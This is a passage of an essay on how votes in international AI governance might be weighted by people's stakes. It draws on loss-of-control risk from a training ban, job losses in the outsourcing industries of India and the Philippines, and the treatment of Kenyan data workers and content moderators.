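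### A stake in the danger and a stake in the rule

Governments vote on rules for AI, and a person's stake in a rule includes both the danger it might reduce and what they would lose under it. A training ban would take income and power from developer states, and it might also delay better medicine, teaching or farming advice that people in poorer states badly need.

It is hard to tell who would lose more from the delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones, which suggests that rich countries would lose more from a ban. But a smaller gain can still matter more to poor people. On the other hand, a ban only on new training would leave existing models available, and countries where few people use AI could still gain a lot from those.

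People who face the same danger can have different stakes in a rule because it burdens them differently. Suppose the rest of anyone's life is worth 1,000 points, and a training ban takes 20 points from an American and 5 from a Filipino. The ban lowers everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by the same unknown amount.

| Cut in the chance of death | Worth to each person | Net effect on the American | Net effect on the Filipino |
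|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −20 | −5 |
| 1 percentage point | 10 | −10 | +5 |
| 2 percentage points | 20 | 0 | +15 |
| 4 percentage points | 40 | +20 | +35 |

The American and the Filipino face the same danger, but their stakes in the ban are never the same. If the ban cuts the risk by four points, both should vote for it, and the Filipino should have almost twice the American's weight. If it cuts the risk by one point, the American should vote against it and the Filipino for it, and the American should have twice the Filipino's weight. At two points the American breaks even, so Brighouse and Fleurbaey's rule gives the American no votes, even though the ban would change his or her chance of being killed. These numbers would also change if the ban delayed a cheap treatment that many Filipinos need, since the Filipino might then lose more from the ban than the American.

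### Whether a shared danger calls for equal votes

Philosophers have debated a similar problem over trade and climate change. Thomas Christiano (a different person from Paul Christiano) holds that equal votes are fair only among people with roughly equal stakes. Álvarez (2016) explains in *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation* that, on this view, stakes need not be equal in every decision, as long as one political system shapes everyone's main interests to about the same degree. People who have little at stake in one decision then have more in another. Christiano calls this sharing a "common world". Citizens of one country usually share one, but people in different countries don't. Some states depend far more on trade than others, so equal votes on trade rules would let countries that hardly trade overrule those that depend on it. A world parliament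 would also leave some groups permanently in the minority.

Thomas Christiano (2016) would prefer an association of democratic states that negotiate agreements and may refuse to join them. In *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, he gives several reasons for keeping states at the centre. States are the best existing means of holding power to account, their systems of rights took a long time to build, and governing the whole world as one would, for now, require an overwhelming amount of information.

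The political theorist Laura Valentini accepts that stakes differ between countries, but in *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy* she follows Brighouse and Fleurbaey in arguing that people can still take part as equals without equal votes, if their say is proportional to their stakes. On this view, people in the Maldives should have more say than people in Britain over how the world responds to climate change, because they have more to lose from it. Valentini grants that reasonable people will often disagree about stakes, but points out that defenders of equal votes have the same difficulty, since they have to show that stakes are roughly equal. She thinks some cases are clear, and that it would be unreasonable to deny that Bangladeshis have a greater stake in climate decisions than the British do.

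Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that Bangladeshis may have a greater interest in a low peak temperature, but not in the question of what the limit should be. In his view, everyone has a large and roughly equal stake in climate policy in the long run. He makes the same point about wheelchair access. Everybody has an interest in getting into public places, so everybody should have an equal say in the rules, unless the majority keeps ignoring disabled people's needs.

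Lefkowitz also thinks the debate skips an earlier question: whether people in different countries need common rules at all. If they can treat each other justly by keeping out of each other's way, they are free to choose whether to make agreements. They have a duty to accept common rules only if keeping apart in this way is impossible. He doubts anyone has found a case where people have this duty but very different stakes in what the rules contain.

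### Testing the three views on loss of control

Lefkowitz's claim about equal stakes is doubtful for climate change, since rising seas could make Tuvalu uninhabitable while most of Britain stays dry, but it is much more convincing for loss of control of AI. The danger also meets his condition for common rules, because a company that trains an uncontrollable model in California can't keep the consequences there. However, the training ban seems to be the kind of case he doubts exists, where people everywhere would need the same rule but it would burden some of them much more than others.

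He could answer that the costs concern one policy, while everyone has the same interest in deciding the question correctly. The figures in the table show how this can be true. Suppose the ban is equally likely to cut the risk by four points or to do nothing. The American then stands to gain 20 points or lose 20, and the Filipino to gain 35 or lose 5, so the average size of the possible gain or loss is 20 points for both. The same holds for any cost between 0 and 40 points, because a higher cost reduces the possible gain by as much as it increases the possible loss. Two people can therefore have the same stake in getting the decision right even if the ban would affect them differently.

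This works only if the two possibilities are equally likely. If the chance that the ban works is one in four, the averages are 20 for the American and 12.5 for the Filipino. Weights based on such averages also no longer guarantee that the weighted majority picks the option that does more good. Even so, the calculation shows why someone who would break even on the best estimate should still have a vote. It also treats all people alike. Lefkowitz writes of the roughly equal stake of "all people on Earth", not of all states, so on his view India should still have more weight than Tuvalu.

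If only the danger counts, Valentini's view gives the same result as Lefkowitz's, because people with equal stakes get an equal say. The two views differ once the burdens of the rule count too. Her reply about clear cases is less useful here. Bangladesh clearly has more to fear from rising seas than Britain does, but whether an American or a Filipino has more at stake in a training ban depends on a probability that experts dispute.

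Valentini holds that some matters, such as murder and slavery, are not open to a vote. If a new model had a 50% chance of killing everyone, its developer would arguably have no right to train it, even if voters approved. Small risks of death are different, since people impose them on each other whenever they drive. Somebody would still have to decide which risks are too large for a vote to permit.

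Thomas Christiano's reliance on consent suits trade better than loss of control. A country that turns down a bad trade agreement can carry on as before, but if Tuvalu turns down a bad AI agreement, it remains in just as much danger, and other states need nothing from it to make the agreement work. The right to refuse is worth far more to the United States and China. Christiano recognises that bargaining power mostly depends on wealth, and suggests open treaty conferences and coalitions of poorer countries that would work rather like trade unions. He thinks states should ideally have equal bargaining power, or at least power in proportion to "population and major stakes". For a danger that is the same for everyone, the second standard again gives India 140,000 times as much power as Tuvalu.

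He would let a state refuse an agreement in good faith if reasonable people disagree about the best approach and the state proposes a workable alternative. One of his reasons is that the world needs to experiment. Countries can learn from a failed poverty programme, but a failed experiment with superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. He would not let states refuse if their refusal would defeat a goal that all of them are bound to pursue, such as peace and security, and he would allow other states to pressure or even coerce those that did. This exception may matter more than the rule, because if a single country with enough chips could cause a catastrophe, it would justify something like the sanctions in the draft treaty.

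Thomas Christiano objects to equal votes because people in different countries have unequal stakes in world affairs as a whole. This objection is also weaker for a body with a narrow task. If the body only decided how much risk of losing control of AI the world should accept, people's stakes in its decisions would be much closer to equal. Their stakes would become unequal again if it also set rules on chip exports or on who may use the models.

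### What follows from AI affecting everyone

The political scientists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal write in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the development and use of AI should arguably be under democratic control because AI affects everyone. In their earlier article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024), they argue that legitimate governance of AI requires at least a minimum of democracy, not only good results.

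Erman and Furendal (2023), in *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction*, explain the minimum through what they call a chain of legitimacy. They compare the European Union's AI Act with Microsoft's internal principles, which have similar aims, such as fairness and transparency. European citizens elect some of the people who make EU law, and elected bodies appoint others, so a chain of elections and appointments connects the law to the people it governs, whereas Microsoft has no such chain. Expert agencies may make detailed decisions if an elected body has delegated the power to them, but the people affected should decide the goals.

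By this standard, the draft treaty's two-member council would be connected by a chain of delegation to American voters but not to Filipinos. Its inspectors could hold delegated authority over people in Manila only if those people had some part in setting up the council. Preventing a catastrophe would not give the council that authority, though someone who expects an AI takeover within three years might reasonably accept a less legitimate council if it could act sooner.

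The argument helps more with deciding who should take part than with deciding how much say each should get. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal say that those affected should have a say "on equal terms". They cite Valentini for this idea of democracy, but Valentini thinks equal terms can mean unequal votes. People would also take part through their governments, which works only if those governments answer to them, so a dictatorship's seat on the council would represent its people in name only.

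### Who should judge the stakes

Developers know most about their models, but they have money at stake in the answer. Outside evaluators have less reason to play down the risk, but they also have less access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it did not ask for redactions. METR had much more access for a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even people who had seen this evidence could interpret much of it in several ways. An official in Manila would have to rely on METR's judgement without being able to check it.

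International panels are less dependent on any one company. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while the experts who wrote it had full control of the text. Most countries had no nominee. Even a panel with a member from every state could not have agreed on a probability of loss of control if the evidence did not support one.

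Thomas Christiano would have states decide together whether another state's refusal to cooperate was reasonable, though he would not excuse a refusal based on beliefs that 97% of well-informed scientists think are mistaken. This standard works against a government that denies that people are warming the planet. Experts agree far less about loss of control of AI, so a government could cite respectable experts for almost any estimate of the risk. States would also need a way to make the joint decision, which raises the question of how many votes each should have.

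If votes depend on stakes in the rule, whoever sets the probability also sets the votes. In the table, lowering the estimated benefit of the ban from four percentage points to one moves most of the weight from the Filipino to the American, who would then vote against the ban. Developer states would therefore have a reason to prefer the lower estimate. Votes based only on the stake in the danger avoid this problem, because the probability cancels out when the danger is the same for everyone. Countries that lose more from a rule could then receive money or access to models instead of extra votes. Voters would still have to decide which experts to believe about the risk, but the estimates would not change how many votes anyone had.

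## Lost jobs in the outsourcing industries of India and the Philippines

Job losses from AI will fall much more heavily on some countries than on others, so the size of the harm affects how votes should be divided, while for loss of control it can cancel out. Giving states votes in proportion to what their workers may lose requires estimating those losses country by country. India and the Philippines are obvious places to start because they sell office work abroad, and AI can now do some of it for much less money.

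### What the two industries sell

The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and took in $40 billion, the economist J.C. Punongbayan wrote in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026). About 1.68 million of them worked in contact centres and related back-office services. PITON-Global, an outsourcing vendor, puts the industry's share of the Philippine economy at around 8 per cent.

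India's industry is larger than the Philippines' and does more software work. *Technology Services Reimagination Ahead* (2026), a report by the Indian government think tank NITI Aayog, puts revenue from technology services at about $265 billion a year, nearly 7 per cent of GDP. The trade association Nasscom, which counts the whole technology industry, estimated revenue of $315 billion and 5.95 million employees for the financial year ending in March 2026, Outlook Business reported.

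Both shares of the economy are close to the industry's revenue divided by GDP. This ratio somewhat overstates an industry's importance, because part of its revenue pays for other companies' goods and services. Still, the Philippines clearly depends more on this work than India does. The industry employs three times as many people in India, but that is about one Indian in 235, compared with one Filipino in 60.

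AI can answer customers' routine questions, process forms and write software. A call costs $2 to $10 when a person handles it, but an AI agent could handle it for pennies, according to the forum post *Where will call center workers go*. The post adds that some companies dismissed their call centre workers and soon rehired them, partly because customers prefer talking to people. Large operators still expect big savings. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that the call centre company TP wants to save €150 to 170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, and that the head of its competitor TaskUs has said AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 per cent.

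AI can also help the people who keep their jobs. Punongbayan cites a 2025 study in which customer support workers with an AI assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained the most. This could still lead to job losses, because a call centre with that gain needs 13 per cent fewer people to resolve the same number of problems. Employment holds steady only if clients send 15 per cent more work.

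### What has happened to jobs so far

Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, found in October 2026 that the number of call centre workers worldwide was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Of the 70 quarters it examined since 2009, only the last eight had fewer workers than the same quarter a year earlier. The decline began in rich countries, at about the time AI chatbots spread.

In middle-income countries, call centre jobs used to grow in step with other office jobs. Since ChatGPT launched, they have stalled or declined while other office jobs have kept growing, so a general slump in office hiring can't explain the change. AI is the most obvious explanation, though something else may have affected call centres at the same time.

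Contact centres in the Philippines added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, growth of almost 4 per cent. The country may be winning a larger share of a shrinking market, so its growth is compatible with losses elsewhere. Punongbayan points out in The Straits Times that this growth does not rule out Filipino job losses from AI. Firms can cut some posts while adding others, and they might have hired more people without AI.

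The industry's main association has also lowered its expectations. In 2022 it aimed for 2.5 million workers and $59 billion in revenue by 2028. It now expects between 1.85 and 2.14 million workers, according to *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026). Punongbayan thinks the old target was too ambitious because it required growth of 9.6 per cent a year, so the cut alone does not prove an AI shock.

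Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026) reports that the association expects revenue of $43.3 billion with 1.85 million workers in one case and $50.5 billion with 2.14 million in the other. Either way, revenue per worker would be about $23,500, roughly 10 per cent more than in 2025. The association is therefore fairly sure that each worker will bring in more money, but it can't predict how much work foreign clients will send, and 290,000 jobs depend on that.

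Headcounts may also miss some losses. Philippine employers can put workers on "floating status", which suspends them for up to six months without dismissing them. Ammachchi reports allegations that the American company TTEC did this to at least 1,500 call centre workers. Philippine companies rarely announce layoffs, and unions say many job losses get little attention.

The Indian figures conflict more directly. The five largest IT firms added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). But the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that the staffing company Xpheno had found a 3 per cent fall in the workforce of major IT companies in 2026. The two counts may cover different months and different kinds of staff. Headcounts can also change a lot within a few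 months. HCLTech, one of the five, lost 3,292 employees in one quarter and added 6,450 in the next (IANS, *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters*, 2026).

Nasscom's annual figures are a better guide to the trend. Revenue rose by 6.1 per cent in the year to March 2026, but employment rose by only 2.3 per cent. New graduates seem to have suffered most. Nasscom's president said that hiring from universities had "come down significantly", according to Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026*.

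Freelancers have done much worse than employees. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) cites a study of a large online marketplace where clients in rich countries hire people in poorer ones. After ChatGPT was launched, the number of outsourced positions fell by an average of 39 per cent and the total value of contracts by 48 per cent. Clients can drop a freelancer at once but may be tied to a call centre by a long contract, so the fall in freelance work could be an early sign of what will happen to the larger industries. Some economists expect AI to help offshore workers instead. Emma Harrington of the University of Virginia, quoted in Fortune (2026), thinks it may do so by making language less of a barrier. Automatic translation of eBay listings had a similar effect, raising exports by 17.5 per cent.

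So far, outsourcing companies in both countries have mostly slowed hiring rather than made mass layoffs. Votes on frontier AI rules would have to reflect what future models might do, and economists usually use measures of exposure for that.

### How economists measure exposure

Exposure is the share of a country's jobs whose tasks AI could do or change. In 2025 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, and Poland's National Research Institute published an index of exposure. The researchers took nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations. They used experts, AI models and a survey of 1,640 workers to score each task from 0 (generative AI can't do it) to 1 (AI can do it entirely).

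They then worked out the average score for each occupation and how much its tasks' scores varied. For example, a job whose tasks all score 0.7 belongs in the highest of four grades of exposure, because AI could do most of it. A job in which half the tasks score 0.8 and the rest 0.1 belongs in a lower grade, because a person would still have to do half of it. Clerical jobs are the most exposed. In the two lower grades, AI is more likely to help workers than to replace them.

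Finally, the researchers used labour surveys to count how many people in each country hold each job. By this measure, a quarter of the world's jobs are exposed. The share is 34 per cent in high-income countries, 25 per cent in upper-middle-income countries, 20 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 11 per cent in low-income countries. The ILO's *How might generative AI impact different occupations?* describes these figures as an upper limit on how many jobs the technology could affect, not as a forecast of losses.

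Gmyrek and his co-authors, who work for the ILO and the World Bank, applied the index to 135 countries with about two thirds of the world's workers. Where a country lacked detailed data on occupations, they used scores from a country with similar characteristics, such as income, internet use and types of job. They found that 32 per cent of jobs were exposed in high-income countries and 15 per cent in low-income ones. The share was at least 30 per cent in the United States and at most 10 per cent in Ethiopia. Worldwide, about 17 per cent of jobs were in the two lower grades and 8 per cent in the two higher ones, where automation is the main danger. Jobs in the higher grades were concentrated in rich countries, while those in the lower grades were spread more evenly.

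One of the study's two corrections to the index is for internet access. In Mali, 12 per cent of jobs are exposed, but only a tenth of the people in them are online, so 1.2 per cent of all workers could use AI in an exposed job. Lack of internet access does less to protect people whose jobs AI could take over, since most of them already work online. Gmyrek and colleagues therefore expect poorer countries to suffer the disruption before they get the benefits. The jobs at risk there are few, but they are often among the best available, and women and young people hold many of them.

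The second correction accounts for differences in the tasks people do at work. Skills surveys from 46 countries showed that workers in poorer countries do less analysis and more manual work than people with the same occupation in rich countries. This correction widens the gap in exposure to AI between rich and poor countries.

But the second correction may be wrong for outsourcing. A Filipino who answers calls for an American bank probably does much the same work as an American who does, regardless of what other office workers in the Philippines do. The surveys for most of the poorer countries also date from 2012 to 2016. Even without the correction, the index gives call center agents in Cebu and Ohio the same score, although Cebu's whole economy may depend on foreign clients.

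### Three measures and three different orders

If votes were allocated by exposure to AI, rich states would gain most. Each American would have about one and a half times the voting weight of a Filipino and at least three times that of an Ethiopian. This ranking would change if votes were instead allocated by a country's dependence on outsourcing, or by its inability to support people who lose their jobs.

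The table below ranks four countries on each measure, from most to least affected. The exposure figure for India and the Philippines is the average for lower-middle-income countries. The last column is also based on income group, because Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that lower-income countries have considerably less money and weaker institutions for supporting displaced workers.

| | Exposure | Dependence on outsourcing | Difficulty of supporting displaced workers |
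|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1st (30% of jobs or more) | Joint 3rd (mostly a buyer) | 4th (high income) |
| India | Joint 2nd (about 20%) | 2nd (nearly 7% of GDP) | Joint 2nd (lower-middle income) |
| Philippines | Joint 2nd (about 20%) | 1st (about 8% of GDP) | Joint 2nd (lower-middle income) |
| Ethiopia | 4th (10% or less) | Joint 3rd (very small industry) | 1st (low income) |

Each measure puts a different country first, so governments would have reason to argue over which measure to use. India ranks first on none of them, but it would do well if votes depended on the total number of outsourcing workers. The gap between India and the Philippines on dependence is too small to trust because one of the two figures comes from a vendor. The difference in outsourcing workers per capita is better evidence that the Philippines should rank first.

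None of these measures is a stake in Brighouse and Fleurbaey's sense. Exposure includes jobs that AI would improve as well as jobs it would end. That is less of a problem than it seems, because people who stand to gain from AI also have a stake in rules that would hold it back. The bigger problem is that exposure counts jobs without measuring how much each worker would lose. A fuller estimate would need three parts:

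loss to a country = jobs lost × loss to each displaced worker + losses to the rest of the economy

Exposure to AI is a rough guide to how many jobs a country might lose. Support for displaced workers affects how much each one suffers. A country's dependence on outsourcing mainly affects the rest of its economy, since shops, landlords and the government lose income when a large industry shrinks.

Suppose AI takes the jobs of 3 in 100 American workers and 2 in 100 Filipino workers. Suppose also that each displaced American loses 10 points of well-being, because they receive unemployment pay and soon find other work, while each displaced Filipino loses 20, because they have little support. The loss per 100 workers is then 30 points in the United States and 40 in the Philippines. The Philippines has more at stake per worker, even though a smaller share of its workers lose their jobs. Giving extra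 weight to losses among the worse off would widen the gap.

Nobody has good figures for how much each worker would lose. In Revelio Labs data from middle-income countries, only 10.8 per cent of the call centre workers who changed jobs moved into technical support, software and similar work, where median pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half took other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. This suggests that many displaced workers would have a moderate loss, though the figures leave out people who found no new job.

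A country should not earn votes just because it gives poor support to workers who lose their jobs. If few Ethiopians lose their jobs to AI, for example, Ethiopia's total loss may be small even though each of those workers suffers badly. But Gmyrek and colleagues warn that AI may prevent many office jobs from appearing in poor countries. In today's rich countries, such jobs gave many women and young people their first decent work. Ethiopia could lose a great deal this way, and an index of existing jobs would not measure that loss.

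A worker's stake also depends on which rule is being voted on. If AI caused the fall in call centre employment, it did so through models that companies already use, and a ban on training new models would not remove those. A call centre worker's stake in the ban therefore depends on which tasks future models could do that present ones can't. The ILO index scores what AI can do now, so it is the wrong measure of how many jobs a training ban would save.

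### An American law with costs in Manila

Foreign clients may also send less work to the Philippines for political reasons. In 2026 American politicians and officials were considering ways to discourage companies from moving call centre work abroad, including the Keep Call Centers in America Bill, which has support from both parties in Congress, and proposals from the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator. The industries in India and the Philippines were preparing to resist, according to The Star's *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (2026). They can lobby Congress and send comments to the regulator, but Indians and Filipinos have no vote on the bill or the proposals.

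The plans could do damage even if they never become law. Punongbayan argues in The Straits Times that the prospect of restrictions may lead clients to postpone expansion in the Philippines, and that economists should study this effect separately from automation. Otherwise, they might blame AI for jobs lost to American politics, and so overestimate the country's stake in AI rules.

Such a law would mostly benefit Americans and mostly harm people abroad. Suppose it moved 100,000 jobs from Manila to Ohio. If a job is worth three times as much to a Filipino with little support as to an American who could find other work, weighting votes by stakes would give the Filipinos 300,000 votes against the law and the Americans 100,000 votes for it. Congress counts only the Americans, and the law might not help them much, because a company that can no longer use a call centre in Manila may switch to a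 chatbot instead of hiring in Ohio.

Giving foreigners votes in Congress would be a drastic remedy, and similar claims would arise over every tariff and farm subsidy. *Defining the demos* proposes leaving the decision to Americans as long as they do not injure outsiders. Whether the law injures Filipinos depends on whether they had any claim to American companies' business, and the same question arises when they lose that business to AI.

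### Whether lost custom earns a vote

Many people would say that nobody is wronged by losing customers to a cheaper competitor. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that anyone who succeeds in a crowded profession gains from others' disappointment, but that the losers have no right to protection unless the winner used force, fraud or treachery. By this reasoning, an American phone company that replaces a call centre in Cebu with a chatbot owes the agents only what they are due under their contracts.

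The history of the industry supports this answer. Philippine call centres grew partly because they charged less than call centres in rich countries. If losing business entitled people to a vote, American call-centre agents should have had a say in whether the Philippines could open call centres. They would probably have voted against it, and more than a million Filipinos might have missed out on good jobs.

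Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theory leads to the other answer, because the loss of a job counts as a stake whatever caused it. Workers would not get a vote on every business decision, such as the phone company's choice of suppliers, but a limit on AI training is a public decision about which technologies those suppliers can use. An American agent who loses her job to a chatbot can vote for politicians who promise better unemployment pay or stricter AI rules. An agent in Cebu who loses the same kind of job to the same model has no vote in the country that regulates its developer.

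Having a say would not guarantee that the agents got their way, because anyone who counts losses from competition also has to count the gains from cheaper services. If a million agents each lost 100 points and 200 million customers each gained one, the customers, with twice as much at stake in total, would outvote the agents by two to one.

Refusing to count job losses caused by competition would bias a vote on a training ban against the ban. The owners of AI companies would have a claim to vote because the ban would stop their companies from doing something they want to do. Call centre workers might lose their jobs without the ban, but they would have no claim because they would lose them only through competition.

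Mill's argument is a good reason to deny that workers have a right to keep their customers, but a much weaker reason to deny them a say in the rules of the market. Renters may vote in a housing referendum even though they have no right to lower rents, and call centre workers have a similar claim to a say in AI rules.

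## Data and data work drawn from poorer states

AI has created jobs for some people in poorer countries, who label images, rate chatbots' answers and screen violent or sexual material for foreign technology companies. Critics often use "data extraction" to mean both this work and the taking of text, images and personal data to train models. Almost anyone who has posted online may have supplied training data, usually with little harm to themselves. Far fewer people do data work, but it can harm them for years.

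### Whose data trains the models

Developers publish little about their training data, so nobody can say how much of it comes from each country. Languages give a rough idea. In Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers have used, more than 40 per cent of pages are in English and fewer than one in a thousand are in Swahili. But language is a weak guide to country, since a page in English may come from Nairobi or New York.

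People who are offline supply little of the text used to train AI models. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, cite UN figures showing that 37 per cent of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67 per cent worldwide. They complain that training data often under-represents poorer countries, whose people then have to use models designed for other places.

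Developers can be criticized for taking too much data from poor countries or for taking too little, and these complaints pull in opposite directions. Requiring consent for every text would give Kenyans more control over their data, but it might also make models worse at Swahili. Allotting votes by how much data developers took from each country would probably give most of them to rich English-speaking countries, while allotting them by how badly the models serve each country would give most to poor ones.

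Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, lets others use its data only in ways that benefit Māori people. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading sentences, and within ten days it had about 300 hours of speech. It used the recordings to build software that transcribes the language, and turned down an American company that wanted to buy them.

The licence binds only those who need something from Te Hiku. OpenAI trained its speech model Whisper, released in 2022, on, by its own count, more than 1,000 hours of Māori audio from the internet. A community can set terms for data that only it holds, but to protect data already online, it needs a rule that binds developers in other countries.

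Governments sometimes agree terms on their people's behalf. In 2020 Kenya's agriculture ministry signed a deal with Microsoft for cloud services to support farming tools that use data on weather, pests and harvests, according to *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026), the Italian version of an investigation by the African newspaper The Continent. A Microsoft platform later sent farmers advice by text message and let seed and pesticide firms advertise to them. This is not evidence that Microsoft trained models on the farmers' data. But the Kenyan state keeps many of its agreements with technology companies secret, so people often can't check the terms.

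### Who does the data work in Kenya

Technology companies seldom employ data workers directly. They send the work through outsourcing firms and online platforms, according to *Kenya*, a study by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinationals. The best-known contractor in Kenya is Sama, which is based in San Francisco and has a large office in Nairobi. Hellerstein (2023) reported in *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* that Sama once supplied most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa.

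Sama also worked for OpenAI. Sama's staff read passages about violence and sexual abuse and tagged them by type so that OpenAI could train a filter to recognise such text. Time magazine reported in 2023 that these workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour under its contracts.

Moderators in Kenya have reported psychological trauma, unfair dismissal and poverty wages. Thirty of them are suing Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each (a little under $1 million), according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. One accuses the companies of abuse and intimidation, and of dismissing people who did not comply. Meta has said it requires its contractors to provide "industry-leading conditions".

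Giving data workers votes in proportion to their stakes would first require finding them, and nobody has a reliable count of them, in Kenya or worldwide. The World Bank's 2023 estimate of the number of online gig workers, a much larger group, ranged from 154 million to 435 million. Data workers may not know which companies they work for. Five African moderators tried to find out by asking for the personal data their employers held on them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*. One of them, Kauna Malgwi, could use European data protection law because Sama has an office in the Netherlands. Sama sent her incomplete data, including part of a non-disclosure agreement.

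### The cases against Meta

Most of the Kenyan court cases concern Facebook moderation, not AI training. They still matter for frontier AI because AI developers hire through the same kind of contractor and could use the same defence.

In May 2022 a former moderator, Daniel Motaung, sued Meta and Sama. He argued that Meta set the working conditions and used outsourcing to avoid responsibility for them. Early in 2023 the companies ended their moderation work in Kenya, and more than 180 people lost their jobs. That March, 43 moderators brought a second case. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was a foreign company that did no business in Kenya. The Court of Appeal rejected this in September 2024, which lets the workers sue Meta in Kenya, but it did not decide whether Meta had wronged them.

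The dispute continued into late 2026. That November, the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan organisation that represents technology workers in court, called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

In a separate case, two Ethiopians and a Kenyan organisation, the Katiba Institute, allege that Facebook's algorithms spread hatred during the war in Tigray. One of the Ethiopians, Abrham Meareg, lost his father, a chemistry professor whom gunmen killed after Facebook posts singled him out. Gathimba (2026) explains in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the High Court agreed to hear the case because Facebook was running a review centre in Nairobi when the plaintiffs filed it in December 2022. Sama stopped the review work about three months later.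 The parties were due back in court in November 2026 to argue over new evidence.

### When a government sides with the companies

Two months after the appeal ruling, the Kenyan government proposed a bill that would make outsourcing firms responsible for their workers' claims, even if another company benefited from the work. SOMO concluded that under the bill workers could still sue Sama, but not Meta. Parliament approved the change in August 2026, according to the Italian version of The Continent's investigation.

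When President William Ruto described the bill at a public meeting in December 2024, he told Sama's representatives that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter", The Standard reported in *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown*. But the bill left Sama liable and protected its clients instead. Workers who have challenged the bill in the High Court say it resulted from lobbying by Meta and Sama, according to Nderi (2025) in *Kenya*. Meta denies advocating for it.

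The government defends the bill by saying it will bring jobs. The bill would also recognise remote workers as employees, which the majority leader in the National Assembly said would create more opportunities, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The fear of losing work is reasonable. Ruto said Sama had been about to move most of its operations to Uganda, and SOMO cites a media investigation that found Meta's moderation work had moved to Ghana. In April 2026 Sama announced it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

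A government can therefore vote against the interests of its data workers even when it wants what is best for its people. Suppose an international agreement would make AI developers liable for how their contractors treat data workers. A thousand Kenyan data workers would each gain 30 points of well-being from safer conditions and better pay. Two thousand other Kenyans would each lose 20 points because developers would move planned jobs to countries outside the agreement. The losses total 40,000 points and the gains 30,000, so the government votes no.

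If Kenya's votes equal the total stakes of its people, it casts 70,000 votes against the agreement. If Kenyans voted directly, the margin against it would be only 10,000. The harm to data workers gives Kenya 30,000 extra votes, and the government casts all of them against those workers' interests.

Barberà and Jackson's formula avoids this inflation because it would count only the surplus of 10,000. But the data workers would still have no vote that they could combine with the votes of data workers in Ghana or the Philippines.

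### Gould on who needs a say of their own

In *The All-Affected Principle and Labor Rights* (Gould 2024), the philosopher Carol Gould argues that all members of an organisation, whether a state or a company, should have equal rights to run it. Outsiders have a right to "democratic input" if a decision seriously affects their ability to fulfil their basic human rights. This might mean speaking at a public forum, or having a share in the decision that rises with how much it affects them. If the decision is likely to affect outsiders more than the people making it, she thinks they need full rights of participation or representation. Officials can't satisfy these rights just by imagining what outsiders want.

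By this test, data workers have a much stronger claim than people whose writing ended up in a training set. Lasting trauma or wages too low to live on would clearly count. Training on an old blog post usually wouldn't count, though training on medical records or private messages might.

It is less clear whether a moderator at Sama is a member of Meta. Gould thinks workers should ideally own and manage the companies they work for, or at least choose their managers. But choosing Sama's managers would not help moderators much if Meta's contract set the pace of work and the budget for counselling. Gould accepts that supply chains can make it unclear where a company ends. The Kenyan courts face a legal version of this problem when they consider whether Meta owes anything to people it never formally employed.

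Gould also warns that if power is shared according to who is affected, those who already have power may control who counts as affected. Her human rights test narrows that question but leaves open who should apply it. She adds that the all-affected principle can't directly settle conflicts between workers and other affected groups, such as the unemployed. The Kenyan dispute is partly such a conflict, because young people without jobs might accept conditions that former moderators are suing over.

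Some of her proposals avoid the problem of allocating votes. One is to make respect for collective bargaining a condition of every trade agreement and foreign investment. A frontier AI agreement could require developers to buy data work only from firms that bargain with their workers' unions. The requirement would help Kenyan data workers even if their government had voted against it, as long as developers couldn't move the work to a country where unions are weak.

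### Macdonald on where a say is useful

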